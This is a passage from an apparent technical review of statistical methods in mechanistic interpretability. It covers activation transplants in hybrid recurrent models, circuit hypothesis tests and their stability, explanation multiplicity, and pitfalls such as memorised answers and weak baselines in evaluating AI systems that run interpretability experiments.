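The hall is the reference candidate. A transplant might make the model more confident that the next word is a place, which would raise the scores of all four. Subtracting the change for the hall removes this shared effect. Let $\ell(c)$ be the model's logit for candidate $c$, which is its raw score before it calculates probabilities, and let $\Delta\ell(c)$ be the change caused by the transplant. The effects of the clue, the row and the donor's answer are

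$$\kappa = \Delta\ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

$$\pi = \Delta\ell(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

$$\alpha = \Delta\ell(\text{office}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

Suppose the transplant raises garden by 3.1 logits, kitchen by 2.4 and hall by 2.0. Subtracting hall's rise as the reference gives $\kappa$ = 1.1 and $\pi$ = 0.4. Without this subtraction, kitchen's rise would look like strong evidence for a row pointer. Each logit of difference multiplies the odds between two candidates by about 2.7, so the transplant roughly triples the odds of garden against hall and raises the odds of kitchen against hall by about half.

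A model might also respond more strongly to one place than to another. Kale and colleagues therefore rotated the garden, kitchen and hall through the three roles and varied the clue independently of the row. The names and places here illustrate the design, but most of these transplants used arbitrary three-letter codes and two-digit numbers.

In Nemotron-H-8B, just before the last attention layer, $\kappa$ was 1.13 and $\pi$ was 0.36, and both intervals excluded zero. The state therefore carried both a clue and a weaker pointer to the row. The clue's candidate ranked first among seven possible answers in 39 percent of cases, versus 14 percent by chance, so the transplant influenced the answer but did not always determine it.

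Repeating the transplant at every layer showed where the models turned the clue into an answer. In all twelve models tested, $\kappa$ peaked just before the layer at which $\alpha$ rose most. Across that layer, the clue's effect fell and the effect of the donor's answer grew. In the three hybrids where this happened at the last attention layer, the clue had no usable effect afterwards. A probe could still decode the clue from the next layer's input in all twelve models, including these three, with an accuracy of 62 to 86 percent (chance is 33 percent).

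### Matched layers and constants fixed in advance

Kale and colleagues tested which recurrent layers supply the clue by using two donor prompts that differed only in whether the clue was Alice or Bob. During the Alice run, they replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with those from the Bob run, then transplanted the resulting state into the recipient. If those layers supply the clue, the effect should move from Alice's place to Bob's. As a control, they made the same swap in an equal number of nearby recurrent layers that had seemed to contribute almost nothing to the clue.

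The table shows how much of each lookup the swapped state produced, as a fraction of the effect of an unmodified Bob or Alice state.

| Model | Bob, selected layers | Bob, matched layers | Alice, selected layers | Alice, matched layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
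| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

In Nemotron-H, swapping the selected layers created 31 percent of Bob's lookup, but swapping the matched control layers created almost as much, so this result is little evidence that the selected layers in particular carry the clue. They stand out only because swapping them removed most of Alice's lookup. The clue may be spread over many layers in this model, including some rated as unimportant in the first screening. In a further control, where the two donors shared a clue but had different answers, swapping the layers left the lookup almost unchanged, so general damage does not explain the loss of Alice's lookup.

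Before running the main samples, Kale and colleagues set the rules for classifying states and recorded them in configuration files. They called a state dominated by the clue if the 97.5 percent intervals for both $\kappa$ and $\kappa-\pi$ lay entirely above zero. They called it balanced if the clue and the row both had an effect and the 90 percent interval for the difference lay within 0.30 logits of zero. Models also had to answer at least 60 percent of the unmodified prompts correctly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was −0.02 with an interval of about −0.16 to 0.12, which is within the 0.30-logit limit.

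These constants were fixed in advance but may not be the right ones, so Kale and colleagues repeated the classification with 18 combinations of interval levels and margins. Every state classed as dominated by the clue stayed in that class, but two states classed as balanced changed class under some settings. The intervals come from resampling whole stories, and there were usually 200 stories.

### Writing a different fact into recurrent memory

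In the hybrids that Kale and colleagues studied, two to eight recurrent layers follow the last attention layer. These layers cannot look back at earlier tokens through attention, so any fact they retrieve has to come from their own recurrent state. In most of the models, the state $H_t$ changes with each token as follows:

$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

The layer stores a value $v_t$ under an address $k_t$, while the factor $a_t$ controls how much of the old content remains. To read the memory, it uses a query $q_t$:

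$$y_t = H_t^\top q_t$$

The output $y_t$ gives more weight to stored values whose addresses match the query. For example, a layer might store "garden" under an address for Alice and retrieve it when the query is about Alice.

To test this, Kale and colleagues ran the model on the question about Alice's ball and replaced only the recurrent states of these final layers, just before the last token. One replacement came from a prompt with Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen and Carol in the hall, and the other from the same prompt with Alice's and Bob's places swapped. Both prompts asked about Carol's cup, so the correct answer to each was "hall".

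If the layers look up Alice, exchanging the places should raise the odds of the kitchen over both the garden (the original answer) and the hall (the answer to the other prompts). The table gives the factors by which the exchange multiplied these odds, and the share of stories in which both rose. By chance, both would rise in about a third of stories, since any of the three places could gain most.

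| Model | Kitchen against garden | Kitchen against hall | Both increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 2.7 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 1.7 | 1.5 | 99% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 99% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 1.3 | 1.2 | 91% |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40% |

Four of the seven models responded to the exchanged fact. In Nemotron-H-8B, exchanging two places unrelated to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. In another experiment, Kale and colleagues rearranged the rows so that the clue and the row pointed to different places. The place the clue pointed to gained more, by a factor of 1.9 in Nemotron-H-8B and 1.4 in Granite-4.0-H-Small.

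The results for the other three models are good evidence that this intervention has no meaningful effect on them. Their intervals rule out changes in the odds larger than about 2 percent, and checks confirmed that the software had installed the new states correctly. RecurrentGemma stores its memory in a different form, without addresses that a query could match. This difference does not explain the results for the two Nemotron models, whose recurrent layers are the same type as those in the models that showed an effect. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 is a compressed version of the 12B model, yet only the 9B model showed the effect. Granite-4.0-H-Micro is not in the table because it scored between 38 and 58 percent on this task, below the accuracy requirement.

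In a further condition, Kale and colleagues also replaced the last token's state with one from another prompt. They first checked that this state could still drive a lookup when the recurrent memory was unchanged. This check failed in four of the 26 combinations of model and wording: two versions of the number task for Nemotron-H-8B, one version of it for Granite-4.0-H-Small, and a reworded story for Nemotron-3-Nano. They did not score the condition in these cases, even though Nemotron-3-Nano's result would have supported their hypothesis. The failures did not affect the main condition, which left the last token's state unchanged.

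The odds can also shift without changing the top answer. If garden was 50 times as likely as kitchen, dividing those odds by 2.7 still leaves it about 19 times as likely. The new memory rarely changed the top answer in ordinary runs, because the last attention layer had already put the original answer well ahead. When the researchers skipped that layer's update at the last token, the exchanged fact replaced the original answer as the top answer in an extra 22 percent of stories in Nemotron-H-8B, but only an extra 1.4 percent in Nemotron-3-Nano.

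Nemotron-H-8B does not depend much on these final layers either. Replacing their outputs at the last token with averages lowered its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7.6 points for five earlier recurrent layers. The final layers can retrieve a fact from memory, but earlier layers have usually produced the answer already.

### Can a transplant create the pathway it appears to find?

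*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raises a more general objection to transplants. Researchers often copy only one direction of an activation vector, chosen because copying it changes the output. The paper shows that such a transplant can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

They give a tiny network as an example. From an input $x$, it computes three hidden values and an output $y$:

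$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no influence on the output. The second can influence the output but is always zero in a normal run. Only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose the recipient has $x = 1$ and the donor has $x = 5$, and we transplant the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The recipient's hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and its output becomes 5, as if the direction had carried the input. This happens because the transplant turns part of the difference in the first unit into a change in the second. Copying both units in full would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

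Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the person who receives an object. They used optimisation to find the directions that changed the answer most when transplanted. The table shows the percentage by which each transplant reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Values above 100 mean that the preference reversed, and negative values mean that it grew stronger.

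| Location | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a feed-forward layer | 46.7 | 13.5 | −8 |
| Common stream of activations | 140.7 | 127.5 | 123.6 |

Inside the feed-forward layer, transplanting one direction had a large effect, even though transplanting the whole layer's activation slightly helped the model. This layer reduces 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning they cannot affect anything that follows. An optimisation method therefore has many disconnected directions to combine with dormant ones. In the common stream, transplanting the direction gave similar results to transplanting the whole activation, and Makelov and colleagues consider transplants there less prone to this problem.

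In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and see these effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They also show that removing the disconnected part is an unreliable test. In the tiny network, the third unit does carry the input. But after removing the part of its direction that cannot affect the output, the transplant raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, rather than to 5, so the test would reject the correct unit. They add that the direction found in GPT-2's feed-forward layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift in preference matters even when the answer stays the same, because several components may contribute to it.

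The reply shows that one of the tests can reject a good direction, but it explains less well why a single direction had a strong effect when the whole layer had none. One possible explanation is that the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues agree this is possible in principle but find it implausible that most such layers would contain a perfectly cancelling pair. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) on the conference version of the original paper. That version kept "illusion" in its title.

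Later work has tried to avoid the problem or measure it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses directions that are as independent of each other as possible, rather than those with the largest effect, and transplants them only in the common stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of copying learned directions with that of copying the whole activation at the same place. It notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine had a larger effect than the whole activation, 140.7 compared with 123.6. Optimisation may therefore exaggerate a real direction's importance as well as produce a false direction. Checking the size of the edit would not reveal this, since copying one direction never changes the activation by more than copying all of it.

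He and Wu, and Kale and colleagues, avoid this search in their main experiments by copying complete messages or states that the model itself produced. The objection still partly applies, because a donor's message can form an unusual combination with the recipient's other activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines when such departures from natural activations are harmless. For AFGW, the best evidence against the objection is that the answer after the transplant matched the model's answer to the complete hybrid story in 2,021 of 2,048 cases. A pathway that exists only because of the transplant would be unlikely to reproduce the model's normal behaviour so closely, including some of its mistakes.

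Distinct answers also limit what a false pathway could explain. Pushing the output towards the donor's answer would not produce "hospital", because that answer depends on the recipient's own fact about Bill. But a pathway can perform a real lookup and still contribute little in ordinary runs, as the final recurrent layers of Nemotron-H-8B do.

The objection also applies to unit 37, because replacing one unit is a special case of replacing one direction. The researcher should also transplant the whole recurrent state from the same donor. If transplanting unit 37 alone changes the agent's action but transplanting the whole state has no effect, the unit may be activating a pathway the agent does not normally use, or the rest of the donor's state may be cancelling the unit's effect.

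### From short stories to deployed agents

None of these models chose actions in an environment. AFGW answered questions about four objects, four people and four locations, and the hybrid models completed generated lists of 17 facts. Researchers can calculate the answer each explanation predicts in such small worlds, but these worlds leave out most of what an agent has to keep track of. Kale and colleagues describe natural text as a direct extension they have not tested.

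Small changes to the stories can change the result. When Kale and colleagues replaced place names such as "kitchen" with room numbers, exchanging the facts in Nemotron-H-8B's recurrent memory no longer had a detectable effect, although the model solved the number task more accurately. Rewriting the numbers as single tokens or as words barely restored the effect. It would therefore be risky to assume that the result for place names holds for file names or error messages in an agent's history.

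He and Wu's test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained language model, comes closest to testing an agent. The model first answered a question with a person's name, then received a table of locker codes and had to give that person's code. Transplanting the representation of the name from another run increased the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128, while the number of answers matching the donor's own increased only from 5 to 11. The increase in hybrid answers appeared in all 16 families of stories (two-sided p ≈ 0.00003). This is good evidence that the model can use a name from an earlier turn as a clue in a later one, although the test had only two turns and one known fact to carry between them.

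Disabling the same model's stored representation of the name lowered accuracy only from 100 to 69 correct answers, so the model often answered correctly without it. A longer history would be harder to study because a deployed agent may have the same fact in its prompt, its notes and its earlier reasoning. If a transplant changes only one copy, the agent can recover the original from another, so finding no effect would be weak evidence about what the changed copy contained.

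Researchers could start with a real agent in an environment where they control the facts, such as the text adventure. They could add a cabinet, so that each game has one lock predicted by "key taken", one in the donor's command, and a reference lock that neither explanation of unit 37 predicts the agent will try. The door, chest and cabinet would rotate through these roles between games. Suppose that after transplants in 40 games, the agent keeps searching in 20, tries the lock predicted by "key taken" in 14, and tries each of the other two in 3. If the transplant only made the agent try locks at random, the agent would be equally likely to try the lock predicted by "key taken" and the reference lock. A split of 14 to 3 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.013, which supports "key taken". The agent tries the lock in the donor's command no more often than the reference lock, although six choices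 are too few to rule out a small effect.

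## How reliable the tests are

Researchers can check a test's reliability by applying it to a network whose workings they already know, or by repeating an analysis with new data and other reasonable settings to see whether the conclusion changes. Most of these checks come from studies of circuits in language models that are not agents. A circuit is a group of components, such as attention heads, and the connections through which they are thought to perform a task. "These heads find the recipient's name" is the same kind of claim as "these 12 recurrent units store whether the agent has the key", so most of the lessons also apply to memory units.

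### Three ideals for a circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three ideals into statistical tests. To run a circuit alone, they replaced the signals on all other connections with zeros or with values from an altered sentence. To disable the circuit, they replaced only the signals on its own connections.

The first ideal is equivalence, which means that the circuit alone does the task as well as the whole model. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's score on one input, the null hypothesis is

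$$H_0:\ \left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$$

Shi and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the circuit may outscore the model on anything from 40 to 60 percent of inputs.

Independence means that nothing outside the circuit helps with the task. If so, the scores of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to the scores of the intact model. A permutation test checks this by comparing the observed relation with the relation after shuffling the scores between inputs. If the model without the circuit still scores higher on the inputs where the intact model scores higher, some useful information remains outside the circuit.

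Minimality means that the circuit has no superfluous connections. For a connection $e$ in circuit $C$, the test measures how much the score changes on average when that connection is removed:

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\,\bigr|$$

Here $s$ is the score on input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without connection $e$. To estimate how much removing an unnecessary connection changes the score, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and removed one of the new connections, repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times. The null hypothesis is that removing $e$ changes the score more than at least 90 percent of these random removals do. Rejecting this hypothesis for any connection means that the circuit contains an unnecessary connection.

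The tests covered six circuits. Two belong to networks that a program called Tracr compiled from short pieces of code, so the role of every component is known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The table also gives the share of inputs on which each of those four outscored the full model.

| Task | Connections | Outscored the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
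| Track the share of x's (hand-built) | 5 | – | by design | pass | pass |
| Reverse a sequence (hand-built) | 11 | – | by design | pass | pass |
| Repeat an earlier sequence | 6 | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| Name the recipient of an object | 963 | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Complete a date with a later year | 235 | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Name the next argument in Python documentation | 24 | 10% | fail | fail | disputed |

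A "pass" means the test did not reject the ideal. One caption in the paper gives the opposite meaning, but the definitions in the text are clear. The paper is also inconsistent about the documentation circuit, which passes the minimality test in the main text but fails it in an appendix.

The hand-built circuits pass every test run on them and the others mostly fail, but this is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems. Shi and colleagues could not run the equivalence test on the hand-built circuits, because these always tie with the full network. The test counts only the inputs on which the circuit does better, so a perfect copy would fail. The hand-built circuits probably could not have failed the independence test, because a compiled network that makes no errors gets the same score on every input, and a constant is independent of everything. Only the minimality test was a real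 check, and it correctly kept all 16 connections.

For a fuller calibration, researchers could also delete a necessary connection from a hand-built circuit, or add a useless one, and count how often the tests detect the error.

### Why small samples make a circuit look better

In most of the earlier examples, rejecting the null hypothesis supports the researcher's claim. In these three tests, the claim is the null hypothesis, so a circuit can pass because there is too little data to contradict it.

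The sequence-reversing network is an extreme case. Its test set has only six inputs, the possible orders of 1, 2 and 3, so no circuit can fail the test at the 0.05 level. Even a faulty circuit that did worse than the network on all six inputs would pass. The null hypothesis allows at most a 60 percent chance of one outcome on each input, which gives a p-value of $0.6^6 + 0.4^6 \approx 0.051$. More data can change the result. For example, a circuit that outscores the model on a quarter of inputs would pass with 20 inputs (p ≈ 0.13) but fail with 100 (p ≈ 0.001).

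The Bonferroni correction similarly favours the circuit in the minimality test, because it makes it harder to declare any connection unnecessary. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal. The circuit that passed the independence test was tested on only 40 sequences.

A stricter design would require evidence that the circuit matches the model, much as an equivalence margin does for claims about an ablation. The circuit would pass only if the 90 percent confidence interval for its share of wins lay between 40 and 60 percent. The test would need about 215 inputs to give a circuit that truly matches the model an 80 percent chance of passing.

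Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. Here, rejecting the null hypothesis supports the circuit. A circuit has to reproduce the model better than at least 96 of the 100 to show that it does better than at least 90 percent of random circuits in general. The circuits for naming a recipient and choosing a year passed even when the random circuits contained 90 percent of the model's connections. The other two passed against random circuits with 30 percent. The circuits are clearly not arbitrary, but they are imprecise. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the year circuit and a fifth of those in the recipient circuit with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

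For the recipient and year tasks, disabling the entire model did less harm than disabling the circuit alone, but only when the replacement values came from altered sentences, not when they were zeros. Replacing only the circuit's values with those from an altered sentence mixes signals from two sentences, so some of the harm is probably what Li and Janson call spoofing.

The comparison with random groups of units is the easiest test to carry over to agents. Suppose a researcher claims that 12 of an agent's 512 recurrent units store whether it has taken the key. Disabling those 12 should then lower its success in locked-door games more than disabling a random group of 12 units that are about as active, for at least 96 of 100 such groups.

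### Repeating the search with new data and settings

Testing a finished circuit cannot show whether the same search would find it again. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were naming a recipient, choosing a later year and matching a verb to its subject. Their search methods use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, then keep the most important connections.

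They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new data sets from the original inputs with replacement and repeated the circuit search on each. The index averaged about 0.56, which is the value for two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 of them. The average was 0.79 with newly generated data sets and 0.80 with reworded prompts. Resampling may exaggerate the instability, because each resample leaves out about 37 percent of the original inputs.

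Some of the variation comes from differences between inputs rather than from the search method. When effects in GPT-2 small were calculated exactly, a connection's effect typically had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its average. Averaging over more inputs can reduce the resulting error. With 100 independent inputs, the standard error is about 5 percent of the average. The gradient estimates varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the average, so small changes in the data can move connections close to the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

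Changing the settings had larger effects. For the recipient task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one search method produced a circuit that shared only one connection out of 14 with the most typical circuit, an index of 0.071. But all seven circuits in this comparison changed the model's answer on at least 69 percent of inputs, so circuits that reproduce the model well might not differ as much.

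Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also note that the index counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core if the other connections change between resamples.

Makou, Niu and colleagues reported evidence of such a core in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in a sequence, using five Pythia models and varying how common the words were. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of connections appeared in all three searches with equally common words. Yet circuits were about as accurate on another search's test data as on their own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. In the four larger models, connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of input recovered nearly all of the full circuit's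 accuracy.

They backed this null result with a positive control. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components in six of the transformers. The analysis that gave the null result detected this difference. They also calculated that their main test had 80 percent power to detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so they could have missed a smaller one.

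*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and checking circuits, offers another example of different circuits with similar performance. The circuit found by one search method reproduced the model's behaviour on the recipient task as well as those found by other methods, but it shared no attention heads with the published circuit.

For the text adventure, a researcher could resample whole episodes, repeat the search for a unit that stores "key taken" each time, and report how often unit 37 comes first. If unit 212 often comes first instead, the two units may store the same fact. The researcher should then test whether changing either unit has the same effect on the agent, because the finding that the agent stores "key taken" can be stable even if the list of units changes between resamples.

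### Thousands of defensible analyses

Two careful researchers can analyse the same network differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much this matters for the recipient task in GPT-2 small. The study combined options for seven kinds of choice, including how to search for a circuit, what to replace disabled connections with, how to score the result and which prompts to use. Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the plan before the main analysis. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations.

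A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement named the part of the network that mattered most (early, middle or late layers) and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, because the rule for choosing a circuit's size yielded no acceptable circuit for the rest. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement named early layers, and the second most common named late layers.

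Circuit size explains much of this disagreement. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, far fewer than the 963 in the version of the published circuit that Shi and colleagues tested. Another 27 percent had 10,000, almost a third of all the connections in the model. Every circuit with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, "early layers, distributed", and these circuits account for 87 percent of the times it appeared. Random circuits of that size also led to only one statement, so the agreement among large circuits is weak evidence about the model.

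Even when the circuits compared were the same size and the statement left size out, the answers to "which layers?" differed in 27.1 percent of pairs. This average includes the largest circuits, whose answers never differed. For sizes from 10 to 2,000 connections, the full statements differed in 34 to 58 percent of pairs. Up to 200 connections, statements differed more often for random circuits than for discovered ones, so the discovered circuits contain information about the model. However, the analyst's choices still strongly influence what that information appears to be.

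Mahale also tested whether different circuits did the same job, as Makou and colleagues had found. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 percent of examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. It stayed below 0.05 at every size, even though accuracy rose from 51 to 95 percent. This contradicts the idea that all the circuits are interchangeable. However, the two studies used different tasks and models, and Mahale varied many more settings, so neither result refutes the other. Mahale has planned a replication on a second model but has not run it.

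A study of unit 37 involves similar choices. A researcher might try three replacement values, two reference sets, two measures of success and two points at which to disable the unit, which makes 24 analyses. If 22 support the claim, the result does not depend much on these choices. If 13 do, the researcher should find out which choice reverses the result. The analyses are not independent evidence, because they all use the same episodes. For a similar reason, Mahale does not calculate a p-value across combinations.

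### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

All these analyses could agree and still share a false assumption. For example, using a transplant as evidence that a unit normally carries information assumes that the transplant does not activate a dormant pathway. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers should state such assumptions, as economists do when they estimate causal effects. They write that a high score for reproducing the model's behaviour does not replace an argument that the proposed mechanism caused that behaviour.

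Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers and found no section dedicated to these assumptions, though six papers discussed them in part. Eight used a performance measure wholly or partly in place of a separate argument for the causal claim. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so these figures do not estimate how common the problem is. Even if the ten papers had been a random sample, finding no such section would be compatible with about a quarter of all papers having one.

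In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections. The audit adds less evidence than its size suggests, because they read only the abstracts and basic details, and an abstract could hardly contain such a section. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all (kappa of 0.26). The case for disclosure rests mainly on the argument and on examples such as dormant pathways, which Lin and Liu acknowledge.

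They propose that a paper should say whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions, test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. They consider the objection that a section covering these points could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that could actually fail.

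For unit 37, a useful entry might read: "We assume that changing unit 37 does not activate a pathway the agent never uses. Transplanting the whole recurrent state had a similar effect, which supports this assumption. If it is wrong, unit 37 can influence the agent but may not do so in ordinary play."

### Whether better methods would be enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many improvements to interpretability methods are themselves statistical, such as comparing a probe with a random baseline or limiting its capacity to memorise. The paper is responding to the objection that each of these failures belongs to a particular method and so calls for better methods rather than more statistics.

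Two newer methods for finding circuits build a check for stability into the search. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats a search under many settings and sorts connections into a core, a group that depends on the settings, and noise. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that small changes to the set of examples leave the circuit unchanged.

The reply is still partly right. The earlier case of two units that hold the same fact needs a different intervention, because repeating the single ablations in a million episodes would not help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also concedes that better estimates of uncertainty do not help when the evidence fits several explanations equally well. Better experiments separate the explanations, and statistics show whether the difference between their predictions is larger than chance would produce.

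### An AI researcher that had seen the answers

Language models can now form hypotheses about a network's components and run experiments to test them. This could make the checks above much less work, but the system running the experiments would also need testing. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such a system from Claude Opus 4.1. In each round, it reviewed the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses about one component and chose the next experiments. It could inspect attention patterns, transplant activations and write new prompts. On average, it used 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component.

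They gave the system six circuits that human researchers had already explained. Another language model, GPT-5, matched the system's explanations to the published ones. The system looked competitive with the experts, although it rarely agreed with them completely. But a simpler version that received one fixed batch of results and could not run its own experiments did about as well. The comparison therefore gave no evidence that choosing experiments improved the final answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that current tools for examining a model's internals have not clearly helped AI systems that explain models.

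The good scores could also have come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the recipient circuit without giving it any data, it listed individual attention heads and their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude's recall was hard to spot in the system's work because Claude never mentioned recognising the task and usually avoided the published terms. In a task about tracking which object is in which box, Claude could guess an explanation close to the published one without doing any experiments.

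One experiment mixed the experimental results for the recipient task with scrambled versions to separate memory from reasoning. Accuracy barely changed with moderate noise but fell substantially once scrambled data made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, so the system did use the results. The experiment doesn't show how much memory helped under normal conditions, because convincing but false data may have led the system away from an answer it could otherwise have recalled.

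The published answers were not always reliable either. An earlier study labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but in 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time. A system that rejected the label would lose points even though its conclusion was reasonable.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a check that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads resembled others in their own group more than those outside it. Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 across five tasks, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the AI researcher's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The check can show that heads belong together, but not that the description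 of their job is right.

### What fresh test cases would add

Testing a system on an obscure or newly made network removes the easiest shortcut, which is reciting a published explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers whose circuits were known by construction, with 163 labelled components. These transformers were trained, which made their weights more natural than those of networks compiled by Tracr. Khan and colleagues left out two networks for the recipient task because a model might remember the answer.

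Their system had to assign each component one of five roles and describe each network's overall task. The best of four language models chose the right role 79 percent of the time. The most common role covers 72 of the 163 components, so always choosing it would score 44 percent. A different model described the tasks best, scoring 83 percent. The weakest model got 67 percent of the roles right but only 25 percent of the tasks, which suggests the role score is a lenient measure. The system also received examples of each network's inputs and outputs, so a fair baseline for the task descriptions is a model given only those examples.

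The stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses. Most failures came later, when they planned incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or left a hypothesis unresolved. Only 52 percent of GPT-5.4's code runs finished without an error, compared with 93 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may do better, but their training data may also include more about these circuits, since the collection of networks is public.

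Researchers can also grade how a system reached its answer. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) judges AI-run studies by their code and its execution as well as their written conclusions. *Mechanist* (2026) gave AI systems the main claims of 16 recent papers, but not the papers or their code. It graded whether the systems kept training and test data separate, changed the network when the claim was causal, and reported their own numbers accurately. The test also needs false claims, because if all the claims are true, a system that confirms everything will look excellent.

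Ordinary p-values also become misleading when an AI researcher revises its hypothesis after every result and stops when one looks significant. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes tests that remain valid under such repeated checking.

A researcher could build 40 new agents for the text adventure and keep them private. In 20 of them, a known unit stores "key taken" and the agent uses it. In the other 20, the decoys, a unit with similar activity only tracks elapsed time. Suppose the AI researcher confirms a key unit in 17 of the first 20 agents (85 percent) and in 6 of the decoys (30 percent). At these rates, if one in ten of the hypotheses it tests elsewhere is true, only about 24 percent of its confirmations will be correct. The 30 percent false positive rate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 12 to 54 percent, so 20 decoys are enough to reveal a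 serious problem but too few to measure it precisely.
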